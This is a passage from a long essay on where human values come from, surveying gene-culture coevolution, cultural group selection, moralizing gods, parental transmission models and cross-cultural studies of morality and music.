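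The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have developed a theory in which genes and culture each change the conditions under which the other evolves. Dairying is the standard example. After herders began to milk their animals, genes that let adults digest milk spread, because people who carried them were better fed and left more children. In populations with a long history of dairying, most adults can now digest milk. *Gene-culture coevolution in the age of genomics* (2010) investigates whether culture has often led genetic evolution in this way, which is plausible because culture normally changes faster than genes do.

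Norms could have had a similar effect on human psychology. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's The Origin and Evolution of Cultures*, quotes a passage on how this might happen. In small societies, people who could not control their aggression ended up exiled or dead, and people whose behaviour embarrassed their families had trouble finding mates. Over many generations, this would favour people who easily learned the local norms and minded breaking them.

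In the honesty model, guilt could spread because it stops people from cheating on impulse. Where nearly everyone is honest and *F* is 5, someone who cheats earns close to nothing while the neighbours earn 3, so a person held back by guilt does better, even though guilt is unpleasant. But guilt would spread only while some people are tempted to cheat. If fear of the fine already kept everyone honest, guilt would make no difference to how many children anyone had.

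That explains guilt over acts that harm the person who commits them. It is harder to explain why people internalise norms that leave them worse off. The economist Herbert Gintis offered an answer in a 2003 model. In the model, people inherit a general capacity to internalise what their elders teach, and most of what elders teach is useful to the learner, such as how to keep clean or store food. The capacity spreads because it benefits people overall. People who have it also absorb some norms that help others but leave themselves worse off, and these norms hitchhike on the useful ones. The argument only works if the benefits of the useful norms outweigh the harm from the others, because if elders taught mostly sacrifice, children who ignored them would do better.

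Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, divide the history of human societies into two stages. Over the past several hundred thousand years, humans evolved the capacity to accumulate culture, and genes and culture together then produced larger and more cooperative societies. Today's vast societies came later, too recently for much genetic change. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) find support for this in what they call "work-arounds", features of modern institutions that use instincts suited to tribal life. An army, for instance, asks soldiers to die for millions of strangers but puts them in small units with people they know. This evidence is suggestive, but armies may also use small units because they are easier to feed and command.

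If this history is right, drives and institutions are harder to separate than they seem. Shame or concern for reputation might now develop without teaching because people's ancestors lived under norms for a very long time. The origin view would then be partly true of the distant past, but the institutions responsible would be old rules about sharing and fighting, since churches and markets arose far too late. No one can observe those rules, and Richerson and Henrich (2012) write in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* that the role of such processes in early human populations has been the field's most persistent controversy.

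### Competition between groups

The honesty model has two stable states but does not explain why a population would reach the better one. In a community of cheats, a lone honest person earns 0 while everyone else earns 1, so honesty cannot spread. Cultural group selection offers an explanation, because communities also compete with one another. Members of honest communities earn 3 from every meeting, compared with 1 in communities of cheats, so honest communities may win wars, raise more children, attract migrants or be copied by their neighbours. Norms and institutions can spread in these ways even if nobody understands why they work.

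Boyd, Richerson and others argue that this process works better for culture than for genes. Migration soon mixes the genes of neighbouring groups, but migrants often adopt local norms, so the groups' norms stay different. In the model, too, a few cheats who move into an honest community become honest because they do better that way. If so many arrive that fewer than a quarter of the people are honest, the community turns to cheating instead.

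One problem is that group extinction spreads traits slowly. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used the extinction rates of groups in New Guinea to estimate how quickly a trait could spread this way, and concluded that a single trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years. That might be fast enough to explain the growth of states since farming began, but it is too slow to explain changes within a lifetime. Copying is much quicker, but people who copy their neighbours' law courts have usually judged that the courts are worth having, so individual judgement explains much of the spread.

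In *Cultural selection*, the philosopher Tim Lewens argues that one can explain how practices become well adapted without appealing to any process resembling natural selection. He favours hybrid explanations, which combine cultural selection with cultural attraction, people's tendency to reconstruct what they learn in forms that come easily to human minds. This seems sensible, since little in the models requires a single process to explain both why an honest community survives and why people first thought of fines.

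The best-known application of cultural group selection is to religion. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues propose a single explanation for two changes of the past 12,000 years: the growth of large, anonymous societies and the spread of religions whose gods watch people and punish wrongdoing.

They argue that people readily believe in gods because they are used to thinking about other minds and can imagine a mind without a body. Most of these imagined gods had little interest in human morals. But people behave better when they think someone is watching, so a group that happened to believe in a watchful, punishing god needed less policing, and its members could trust fellow believers they had never met. Such groups grew, conquered others or attracted converts, and their beliefs spread with them. Over many centuries, competition between groups produced combinations of beliefs,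 rituals and rules of conduct.

Fasting may also help to pass on religious beliefs. A child cannot check whether adults who talk about God mean it, but adults who go hungry for a god probably do. Norenzayan and his colleagues call acts that would make little sense without the belief "credibility-enhancing displays", and they expect children to learn more readily from people who perform them. On this account, the early Christians' weekly fast would have helped to persuade the next generation, whatever its founders intended.

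In this theory, drives and institutions shape each other, and institutions have an unusually large role. The capacities that make gods believable are old, while religion extends or strengthens people's concern for fellow believers they don't know. Norenzayan and his colleagues say that religion is only one route to large-scale cooperation and that large societies may in turn help sustain belief in moralizing gods. They predict that these gods will be more common in larger societies and that believers will follow norms better when no human is watching. Researchers have tested the first prediction with historical databases such as Seshat, and the second with economic games.

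### Institutions that fit evolved minds

In a chapter of Boyer's *Human Cultures through the Scientific Lens* (2021), the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen ask why institutions have such similar designs in places with little else in common. Economists often explain institutions by their ability to reduce uncertainty. Boyer and Petersen agree that a noisy public wedding does this, because everyone learns at once that two people are no longer available as mates. But many other arrangements could reduce uncertainty, so this does not explain why marriage so often joins sex, shared resources and the care of children in one institution, or why many societies allow divorce but few have fixed-term marriages.

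Boyer and Petersen argue that natural selection has given people specialised expectations about mating, fairness and punishment. Children do not have to learn from scratch that couples share resources, only local details such as how many spouses a person may have and how to end a marriage. Boyer and Petersen think this explains why some rules are explicit while others are unstated. They also predict that institutions that fit evolved intuitions will develop more easily, take less effort to follow and last longer. Mencius implied something similar when he asked whether teaching people morality must mean mutilating them, as a carver mutilates a willow.

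Boyer and Petersen's other examples are criminal law and shared resources. Even young children judge some wrongs to be worse than others, including wrongs they have never come across, and people everywhere seem to want punishments that match the offence. Legal codes can build on both intuitions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that successfully manage fisheries or irrigation tend to define clearly who may use the resource, let users make rules suited to it, monitor its use, and impose graded penalties. Boyer and Petersen point out that such rules would be useless to people who could not recognise a cheat or had no sense of a fair share.

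Luther Lee Bernard's complaint about instincts also applies to intuitions, which are easy to infer from the very institutions they are supposed to explain. Boyer and Petersen partly avoid this problem by citing independent experiments, for example on how quickly people detect someone who takes a benefit without giving anything in return. Their evidence on marriage is weaker. They treat the assumption that marriage joins a man and a woman as so intuitive that most cultures never state it. Yet since 2001 dozens of countries have opened marriage to same-sex couples, and in many of them most people soon came to approve. An unstated assumption may be merely familiar, and easier to change than the theory implies.

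### Subjective selection

The anthropologist Manvir Singh gives people's own judgements a larger role. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, he argues that people keep and pass on whatever seems to them to serve their goals, and that over time this shapes technology, magic, art and institutions. A practice can therefore spread because it looks effective, whether or not it works.

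Singh arranges goals in a hierarchy. Natural selection has given everyone the few goals at the top, such as food, sex, status, security and information. People choose the instrumental goals below them as means to the higher ones. A parent who cares about a baby wants it to sleep, and therefore wants a song that will calm it. People evaluate their options sometimes by habit, repeating what has worked before, and sometimes by planning, using their beliefs about the world to guess what would happen. They keep what seems best, others copy and change it, and many rounds of this produce lullabies. The songs turn out alike because parents everywhere have the same problem and babies respond to similar sounds.

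People's beliefs affect how they evaluate a practice, so societies with different beliefs can adopt different practices. In Song dynasty China, people used lizards in rain magic because lizards look like dragons, which were associated with rain. The method should have little appeal where nobody connects dragons with weather. People's evaluations can also keep some useful practices from spreading. The benefits of handwashing are delayed and hard to notice, so for much of history people saw little reason to do it.

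A theory which says that people keep what seems useful could explain anything after the fact. Singh replies that each explanation has to name the goal and say what makes the practice look like a good way to reach it. Once it does, it yields at least five predictions:

1. People who have the goal will adopt the practice more often than people who do not.
2. If people are offered something that they judge better for the goal, they will rely less on the practice.
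3. If the practice comes to seem more or less effective, their reliance on it will change, even when its real effectiveness stays the same.
4. Such a change will affect activity in the brain regions that register the difference between expected and actual reward.
5. It will affect use of the practice more when people are pursuing that goal than when they are pursuing another.

The third prediction best distinguishes Singh's theory from its rivals. If group competition alone sustained a practice through benefits that nobody noticed, whether people think it works should matter less.

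Singh applies the theory to shamans, who enter unusual states to deal with spirits and offer services such as healing. Illness and weather are important and hard to control, so people are willing to try remedies that may not work. Specialists compete for clients, and clients prefer the ones who seem least like ordinary people, which encourages trances, harsh initiations and self-denial. In field experiments with the Mentawai of Indonesia, Singh and Joseph Henrich found that participants inferred supernatural power from a shaman's self-denial. Fasting appears to fit several theories, because observers might take it as a sign of special powers, sincere belief or self-control. Researchers would have to ask observers which of these they infer.

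Theories of group cooperation usually treat punishment as a cost that deters cheats, like the fine in the honesty model. Singh and Léo Fitouchi argue instead that many justice systems exist mainly to repair relations between the offender and the victim, who wants compensation and may otherwise take revenge. In northern Somalia, people formed groups of up to several thousand members who shared blood money payments after a killing. Each member's share was so small that it can hardly have deterred anyone, but the payment as a whole ended the immediate hostility between the two sides. Singh accepts that other systems, such as those protecting shared resources, probably work by deterrence.

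### Gods as a means of policing other people

Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing* to explain belief in moralizing gods, which Norenzayan attributes to competition between groups. They note recent evidence that such beliefs are also found in smaller societies and may have little effect on cooperation. If so, the beliefs could not have spread by making groups more cooperative.

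They suggest that people endorse these beliefs to influence one another. Everyone has an interest in how others behave, and most people assume that others would cheat less if they feared divine punishment, so promoting belief in a punishing god seems useful. A chief might do so to extract tribute, and a neighbour might do so to protect the common store or to look like someone who protects it. When people all distrust one another a little, they all promote the belief and police one another. In some religions, belief itself becomes a duty, since people suspect that unbelievers have no reason to behave well.

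In Norenzayan and his colleagues' theory, belief in a watchful god has to improve conduct, at least among fellow believers, in order to last, whereas in Fitouchi and colleagues' theory people only have to think that it does. Fitouchi's theory also offers an explanation for religious decline, since people who already trust others to cooperate, perhaps because courts and police are reliable, have less use for such a god. Norenzayan's theory can explain the same decline if secular institutions take over religion's role in improving conduct. Falling belief is therefore weak evidence for either theory, and testing whether belief changes how people treat strangers would provide better evidence.

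The two accounts have very different implications for values. If Norenzayan is right, religion has probably led people to care about, or at least deal fairly with, strangers whom they would otherwise have ignored. On the rival account, belief in the gods expresses an existing wish to control other people's behaviour, and may have left values much as they were.

Still, people can recommend a belief they don't hold, and divine punishment frightens only those who take it seriously. Strategic motives explain very well why people preach, but explaining why their children believe probably requires something like the credible displays in Norenzayan's theory. The two accounts could fit together if people preach to manipulate others and sacrifices made out of devotion make the message convincing. Children who grew up with both the preaching and the sacrifices might come to care about fairness for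 its own sake, though neither the preachers' aims nor the theory of policing requires this.

### Where people get their goals

In 2026 Singh extended subjective selection to the complex traditions found in nearly every society. He suggested that a new, isolated society, like the island the anthropologist Robin Fox once imagined, would develop them again. A journal published 27 commentaries on this proposal in July 2026. The objection most relevant to the origin of values is that the theory takes goals for granted.

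*Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems* argues that people acquire goals from one another and that goals accumulate over generations, as tools do. Each solution creates a new problem, and people soon pursue aims that no fixed psychology could have contained. The commentary adds that people need language to agree on shared goals. Another commentary argues that social norms determine which goals people maintain and which they suppress, and a third argues that goals arise from people's dealings with their surroundings rather than simply existing in the mind beforehand.

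A medieval merchant might leave money for masses to shorten his time in purgatory. He wasn't born with this goal, but acquired it because the church taught him about purgatory. Singh could reply that the merchant was seeking security, one of the universal goals at the top of the hierarchy, by means that made sense given his beliefs. That is reasonable, but if every learned goal counts as a means to food, status or security, it is hard to say what would count as a new goal.

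Singh already allows for much learning lower down the hierarchy. He cites mines in seventeenth-century Europe, where flooding created a need for drainage that led to an early steam engine. Whether teaching can add anything at the top remains in dispute. By Bowles's test for changed preferences, the masses were only a means if the merchant stopped paying for them once he no longer believed in purgatory. If he went on paying because he had come to value honouring the dead for its own sake, the church had helped to give him a new standard. Subjective selection can easily explain the first case, but it needs an account of internalisation to explain the second.

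Other commentators questioned how much the theory covers. Heintz and Nettle (2026), in *Language is a super-attractor*, accepted that speakers' goals explain many features of language but pointed out that learning and perception also shape it without anyone intending them to. A commentary on moral progress argued that the widening of moral concern and the decline of cruel punishment do not look like people pursuing their own usual ends. Another described subjective selection as one way selection between groups could work, and warned against presenting it as an alternative to group selection. That seems right for copying, because people who adopt their neighbours' courts when the neighbours look prosperous are both making a subjective judgement and spreading a successful group's institutions.

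In his reply, Singh writes that the commentators mostly endorsed the attention to goals and evaluation but asked for more about power and influence. He sees many of their objections as part of wider disagreements about how to study culture scientifically. The request about power is fair, because a landlord and a tenant may judge the same institution by very different goals, and the landlord's judgement may be the only one that counts. A practice can then survive for centuries even if most of the people who follow it think it serves them badly.

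### Guilt, and what happens when the fine goes

The honesty model can represent internalisation if cheats pay a second cost, guilt, which they feel whether or not anyone catches them. Call it *g*. Honesty now pays when

3*q* > 1 − *g* + (4 − *F*)*q*.

If the community abolishes the fine, *F* becomes 0 and the condition reduces to *q* < *g* − 1. This holds for every possible *q* when *g* is 2.5, so honesty survives, but it never holds when *g* is 0.5, so honesty collapses. Guilt must exceed 2 to keep everyone honest, because a cheat among honest people earns 5 instead of 3.

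| Guilt (*g*) | With the fine (*F* = 5) | Without the fine (*F* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All honest or all cheating, divided at *q* = 0.25 | All cheat |
| 0.5 | All honest or all cheating, divided at *q* = 0.125 | All cheat |
| 1.5 | All honest | Half are honest |
| 2.5 | All honest | All honest |

An observer who visited the four communities while the fine was in force would find them all honest, and could tell them apart only after it was removed. In the third row, guilt is moderate, so cheating is worthwhile when there are many honest people to exploit but not when they become scarce, and the community settles at an even mixture of honest people and cheaters. Everyone in this model feels the same guilt, so a partial decline in honesty after an institution disappears need not mean that some people had the value and others lacked it.

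In this model, the *drives* are the motives that make people care about the payoffs, together with any inherited capacity for guilt. The *institution* is the fine and the shared expectation that others will enforce it. The *value* is the standard that makes cheating feel wrong even without a fine, and *g* measures its force. The three views differ on where *g* comes from. On the origin view, *g* starts at zero and grows because people live under the fine. On the expression view, *g* was high from the start, and people invented the fine because they already hated cheats. On the two-way view, people inherit the ability to feel guilt but learn how much to feel and about what. The model cannot distinguish between these views because it treats *g* as given. To do so, it would need a rule for how *g* changes from one generation to the next.

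### What parents pass on

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier provide such a rule in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001). They assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own preferences. A devout mother, for example, wants her son to be happy and thinks he will be happier if he is devout.

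Suppose that the fine has gone and that there are two kinds of people. The scrupulous have a *g* of 2.5 and are always honest, and the unscrupulous have a *g* of 0 and always cheat, so *q* is also the share who are scrupulous. Each parent has one child. A scrupulous parent succeeds in passing on scruples with probability *a*, and an unscrupulous parent succeeds in passing on the lack of them with probability *b*. A child whose parent fails picks up the trait of a random adult. From one generation to the next, *q* then changes by

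(*a* − *b*) × *q* × (1 − *q*).

If *a* and *b* never changed, the type whose parents succeeded more often would eventually make up the whole population. But parents can decide how hard to try. When nearly everyone is scrupulous, a scrupulous parent can make less effort because the neighbours will teach the child much the same values, whereas parents in a small minority have to rely on their own teaching. In a simple version of the model, each parent's chance of success equals how much that parent minds having a different sort of child, multiplied by the share of people of the other sort. If we set how much parents mind at 0.6 for the scrupulous and 0.2 for the unscrupulous, their chances of success are equal when 75 per cent of people are scrupulous. The population moves towards that figure from either side and stays there.

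A value can outlive its institution indefinitely, even where it makes people poorer. When 75 per cent of people are scrupulous, they earn an average of 2.25 and cheats earn 4, so scruples would die out if children copied the most prosperous adults. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004), in *Cooperation as a Transmitted Cultural Trait*, analysed a similar game between strangers who meet only once. For various ranges of their assumptions, parents' efforts to pass on their values kept some cooperative people in the population permanently, including in settings where cooperation dies out in models driven by payoffs alone.

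This makes the loss of an institution harder to interpret. If families teach a value effectively enough, it may persist at a lower level instead of fading with the last people who grew up under the institution, and an observer a century later could mistake it for the expression of a drive. Studying children raised by people without the value should distinguish the two. If the value reappears among these children, teaching by parents cannot be the whole explanation.

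There is also an evolutionary argument for imperfect empathy. Natural selection may favour parents who pass on their own traits over those who steer their children towards whatever trait is currently most successful. If conditions keep changing, and learning a trait that differs from the parents' own puts a child at even a small disadvantage, a family that switches every time may do worse in the long run than one that keeps the same trait. Parents' stubbornness could itself be partly a drive, which would then explain some of the lasting influence of institutions.

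*Cultural Transmission and Religion* applies the family model to faith and adds religious leaders and organisations, which compete with parents by deliberately trying to influence what people believe. It also considers how different beliefs and practices blend, which a model with only two fixed traits leaves out. A bishop who runs the local school, for example, changes which adults a child is likely to copy if the parents fail to pass on their own beliefs. He can therefore spread scruples or fasting through families that would not have made the effort to teach them.

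## What is shared and what varies across cultures

The ideal test of whether separate societies arrive at similar values would be to settle people without traditions on several islands like the one Robin Fox imagined, and return after a thousand years. Anthropologists can only study existing societies, whose members have traded with, fought and copied one another for a very long time.

### How anthropologists compare societies

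Most large comparisons of cultures use the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies (detailed descriptions of a people's way of life, usually by someone who lived among them). Indexers have tagged each paragraph with subjects such as "infant care" or "warfare". Researchers can find every paragraph on a subject and code it, which means recording whether it describes what they are studying. Economists have coded folktales in a similar way.

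Coding produces a table with a row for each society, but the rows are not independent. Suppose that 20 cattle-herding societies prize obedience and 20 fishing societies do not. If all the herders descend from one people and all the fishers from another, these 40 rows amount to only two independent cases, and chance could easily explain the link between herding and obedience. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. To reduce it, many researchers use a sample of 60 well-documented societies, one from each of 60 cultural groupings around the world. The sample can't remove the problem entirely, because even distant peoples share ancestors and trading partners.

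Ethnographers also record selectively. They write about what interests them, what their hosts let them see and what strikes them as odd. An ethnographer who takes it for granted that parents care for their children may never mention it, so a gap in the record does not show that a value is absent.

### Seven rules about cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used these 60 societies to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to derive seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should approve of if the theory is right: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess. They predicted that no society would condemn any of these. John Locke, by contrast, wrote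 in 1690 that almost every moral rule is condemned by some society.

Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the paragraphs that seemed relevant. Of the 962 moral judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer wrote that people admire open theft because it shows the thief is not afraid of anyone. Seven other passages recorded that people in Chuuk respect property.

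*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) covers 256 societies. The researchers listed words for each kind of behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "fealty" for deference, and had a computer count them in paragraphs about ethics. They then used the hand-coded societies to estimate, from the word counts, where a human coder would have found each moral. The table gives the share of societies in which each method found each moral.

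| Moral | Human coders, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The first two columns describe the same societies, so most of the difference between them is error. The program flagged 579 paragraphs from these societies as being about family morality. Human coders had found only 138, and the program caught 110 of those. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably makes similar errors in the other 196 societies, so the true figures for those societies should resemble the figures for the first 60. That is plausible, but counting words cannot separate "people ought to favour their kin" from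 "people ought not to favour their kin". The larger study therefore adds little support for the finding that no society condemns these behaviours.

The low figure for fairness mostly reflects a narrow definition. Coders were supposed to count only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder at first counted ordinary sharing too, and agreed with the others on fairness only a little more often than expected by chance. Gaps in the record also matter, since the coders found more of the seven morals in societies on which the archive held more paragraphs. They found only one among the Somali, although Singh and Fitouchi noted that some Somali formed groups of thousands who shared blood money payments. Such people very likely had an ideal of group loyalty.

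A more serious problem is that broad categories make universality easy to find. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own one another. A society with slave markets and one in which nobody owns land both count as respecting property. The coding rule also made approval easy to find, because it counted a bare mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as a favourable judgement. Many of the relevant words already imply approval. People who scorn deference are likely to call it servility, and a coder may not recognise that both words describe the same behaviour.

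The theory can also account for most apparent exceptions, because it implies that any cooperative act people condemn must have interfered with some larger form of cooperation. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would refute the theory, since some utilitarians deny that family ties have special moral weight and some anarchists reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that they had searched for whole societies with such views and found none, so these people are probably outliers. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, objected that many moral rules, such as the Hindu rule against killing cows, have nothing to do with cooperation. This objection does not affect the finding about the seven behaviours, but it shows that the list leaves out much of what people moralise. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo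 lists* raises the same doubt about theory-driven lists in general.

### What people list for themselves

One way round the problem is to let people name their own categories. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues (2018) asked more than 600 people at eight field sites to list up to five behaviours that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad person. The sites ranged from Hadza forager camps in Tanzania to a Siberian city.

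They scored each answer by its place in the person's list. If someone gives *n* answers, the answer in place *k* scores (*n* + 1 − *k*)/*n*, so honesty scores 0.8 when it comes second out of five. They then averaged each item's scores over everyone at the site, counting zero for people who did not mention it. A high average means that many people listed the item early.

Across the whole sample, the leading marks of a good person, apart from vague answers such as "has a good heart", were generosity, helpfulness and honesty. Theft led the list for a bad person, followed by dishonesty, violence and the use of drugs or alcohol. The leading answers at each site were more varied:

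| Site | A good person | A bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Is generous | Steals |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Is hospitable | Steals |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Is loving | Murders |
| Lovu, Fiji (Indian descent) | Is honest | Steals |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church | Steals |
| Mauritius (Indian descent) | Speaks well | Is violent |
| Marajó, Brazil | Is helpful | Is ignorant or arrogant |
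| Tyva Republic, Russia | Is honest | Is dishonest |

These lists are better evidence for common themes than the coded ethnographies are, because participants named theft and generosity without being prompted. But people making a short list write down what comes to mind, which may be whatever causes trouble locally, and those who don't mention murder presumably still object to it.

Churchgoing in Yasawa is the clearest sign of an institution's influence. No basic drive is specific to attending church, and Christian missionaries reached Fiji only in the nineteenth century. Purzycki and colleagues tentatively classify churchgoing as group loyalty, which would make it another example of a universal moral. Under that broad label, churchgoing expresses a basic drive, but in the villagers' own words it is a value that did not exist there two hundred years ago. Both descriptions are accurate, so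 choosing between them cannot settle whether the institution created the value. To find out whether the church changed what people care about, researchers would need to know whether the villagers value attendance only as a sign of loyalty.

The answers also illustrate Galton's problem. "Speaks well", meaning politely and considerately, ranked high only in Mauritius and Lovu. Both communities descend from Indian migrants, so they probably inherited the ideal from a common source.

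### Song and the sense of beauty

Ellen Dissanayake's theory that people everywhere make ordinary things special implies that no society should lack art. This seems to be true, or very nearly true, of song. Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and diversity in human song*, found descriptions of music for 309 of the 315 societies in the archive, and other sources described it in the remaining six. But a society can lose a form of song, as the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost lullabies after their population collapsed.

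Mehr and colleagues then coded 4,709 descriptions of singing from the 60-society sample, noting details such as who sang, who listened and what the occasion was. The descriptions varied along three main dimensions: how formal, how lively and how religious the event was. On each dimension, songs varied about six times as much within a typical society as between societies. A lullaby and a funeral song from the same village are therefore likely to differ more on these dimensions than the average songs of two continents. But the dimensions describe occasions rather than melodies, and they account for only about a quarter of the variation in the coded details.

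Mehr and colleagues also corrected for selective recording. For each behaviour, they compared how often it appeared in passages about song with how often it appeared in random passages from the same books. Dance appeared in 1,499 of the song passages, compared with 431 expected from the random passages. Of 20 proposed links between song and other behaviour, 14 held up under both methods, including those with infant care, healing, mourning and religious activity. The evidence for a link with war was mixed.

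In a study of how songs sound, 29,357 visitors to a website listened to recordings from a set of 118, drawn from 86 societies, and classified each as a dance song, a lullaby, a healing song or a love song. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The visitors correctly identified 54 per cent of dance songs and 46 per cent of lullabies, but only 26 per cent of love songs. Musical training made little difference. People across cultures appear to use similar sounds to rouse dancers and soothe babies, but to have no common way of singing about love.

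People from different cultures can differ in which sounds they find pleasant. Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others harsh, or dissonant, and many scientists had assumed that this preference was innate. In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, Josh McDermott and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands and have had little contact with Western music. They rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant, although they could hear the difference and disliked rough, grating sounds as much as Americans did. Bolivians in towns and cities preferred consonance, but less strongly than Americans.

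This is good evidence that people learn to prefer consonance from the music around them. It is not conclusive, since people in Bolivian cities differ from the Tsimane' in more than their music. But it rules out the claim that everyone has the preference. Pierre Bourdieu held that people mistake trained taste for natural taste, and whole professions seem to have made that mistake about consonance.

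The results for rhythm are more mixed. Nori Jacoby and colleagues (2024) tested 39 groups of people in 15 countries. Each person heard a random rhythm and tapped it back, then repeatedly listened to their own latest tapping and copied it. Small errors accumulated until the rhythm settled into a pattern that the person found easy to reproduce. In every group, people drifted towards rhythms whose intervals form simple ratios, such as 1:1:2. But groups favoured different ratios, often ones common in local music. A shared tendency thus narrows the options, and local tradition makes some of them more familiar than others. The two-way view predicts this pattern, although the experiments measured what people find easy to reproduce, which is not quite the same as what they value.

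### Shamans and punishing gods

Few institutions are as widespread as shamanism. The anthropologist Michael Winkelman coded 47 societies, and more than 90 per cent had shamans of the kind Singh describes. A later review found shamanism in 29 of 33 hunter-gatherer societies, and some of the four exceptions are doubtful. The Mbuti of central Africa consulted a healer from a neighbouring farming people, and the Tiwi of northern Australia had "clever" men who foretold the future. The total depends on the definition, however, and Winkelman himself classed many of the specialists who fit Singh's description as healers or mediums, not shamans.

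Scholars long thought that only large societies had gods who punish immoral behaviour, partly because of how databases coded religious beliefs. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) lists several biases in the databases, including missing information, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories. One widely used code recorded whether people believed in a "high god" who created the world and cared about human morality. It did not count lesser spirits, however strict, so it would miss the water spirit that the Mentawai of Indonesia believe makes people ill for failing to share meat. Small societies also tend to have less complete records, so a researcher who treats a blank as a "no" is likely to undercount their punishing gods.

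Researchers have since asked people in 15 societies directly about 28 gods and spirits. People were more likely than chance to say that a local god punishes theft, murder or deceit. They said this even of some gods that nobody had thought of as moral, including two among the Hadza. Direct questions may exaggerate this, since people who have never thought about a spirit's view of theft may assume that it agrees with them. Christianity, Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism has also reached most of these societies and may have influenced the answers.

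The revised picture complicates Norenzayan's account of moralizing gods. If small societies already had punishing spirits, the growth of societies cannot explain why people first believed in them. It might still explain why some gods came to watch everyone, everywhere, while a local spirit cares only about meat-sharing in a few villages.

### From universal to innate

The universality of a practice is weaker evidence against a purely cultural origin than it seems. *Musicality in human vocal communication* sets out the common inference that if all people make music, it is hard to maintain that music has a purely cultural origin. But in his encyclopedia entry *Cultural Universals* (2025), Singh points out that every known society uses fire and that dogs are found almost everywhere. People spread dogs by breeding them and passing them on. Fire is useful wherever people are cold or have food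 to cook, so they have good reason to learn to use it whatever their instincts.

Besides an innate tendency, then, at least three things can make a value universal:

- **Common problems.** Any group whose members store food will suffer from thieves, and rules against theft are an obvious remedy. Luther Lee Bernard made this argument against the instinct theorists.
- **Shared descent.** All living people descend from populations in Africa, and some customs might simply have survived since then.
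- **Diffusion.** People copy their neighbours, and missionaries, traders and empires have carried ideas around the world.

If peoples inherited a custom from common ancestors or borrowed it from neighbours, related or neighbouring peoples should resemble one another most. Passmore, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories*, compared songs, languages and genes from 121 societies. Societies with related languages or similar genes had only slightly more similar music, with exceptions in regions such as Southeast Asia. So ancestry explains little about which societies sing alike. It could still explain why they all sing, but languages change beyond recognition within about ten thousand years, and a custom that lasted much longer would need something to sustain it, probably a drive or a problem that never went away.

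These last two explanations are much harder to tell apart. A theory that treats morality as a set of solutions to common problems cannot separate them, and Alfano and colleagues say theirs is neutral about whether innate feelings, inherited norms or deliberately built institutions produce those solutions. Their results would look the same if every society had invented respect for property independently and taught it to each generation. The best clues are recurring details that the problem does not require. Theft gives people a reason to protect property, but they have no comparable reason to prefer rhythms in simple ratios. The rhythm experiments are therefore better evidence of a shared disposition than the figure of 90 per cent for property, even though property matters far more to how people live.

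Nor does variation between societies prove that culture is the cause, since the same disposition can produce different behaviour in different circumstances. Singh gives the example of jealousy, whose severity varies between societies, partly according to how much fathers invest in their children. A difference between two societies might therefore reflect learned values or only a common drive responding to local conditions.

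### How people rank values, and whom they apply them to

Two societies can share the same values and still disagree about what to do when those values conflict. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a moral was present, but they had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. In another comment on their article, the philosopher David Wong gave an example from ancient China. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right even against his father. Both men valued family and justice and belonged to the same tradition.

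The free lists come closer to measuring such priorities. Among the people who also took part in an economic game, 40 of 76 in Lovu named honesty as a mark of a good person, compared with 1 of 76 in inland Tanna. Honesty is clearly less prominent in the Tanna participants' idea of a good person, though they probably still mind being lied to. If Schwartz is right that a few basic values are universal, differences of this kind are the place to look for the influence of institutions. Purzycki and colleagues acknowledge that eight sites are too few to show what causes these differences.

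People also differ in whom they think a rule protects. The examples of admired theft that Alfano and colleagues found often involve stealing from outsiders. A Bedouin who stole an enemy's cattle could be proud of it, and on the island of Wogeo, near New Guinea, relatives laughed when boys robbed the gardens of another village. But some Greek shepherds admired a skilful animal thief even when he stole from them. Still, a coder who records that a society "respects property" learns very little about whether outsiders' property is safe.

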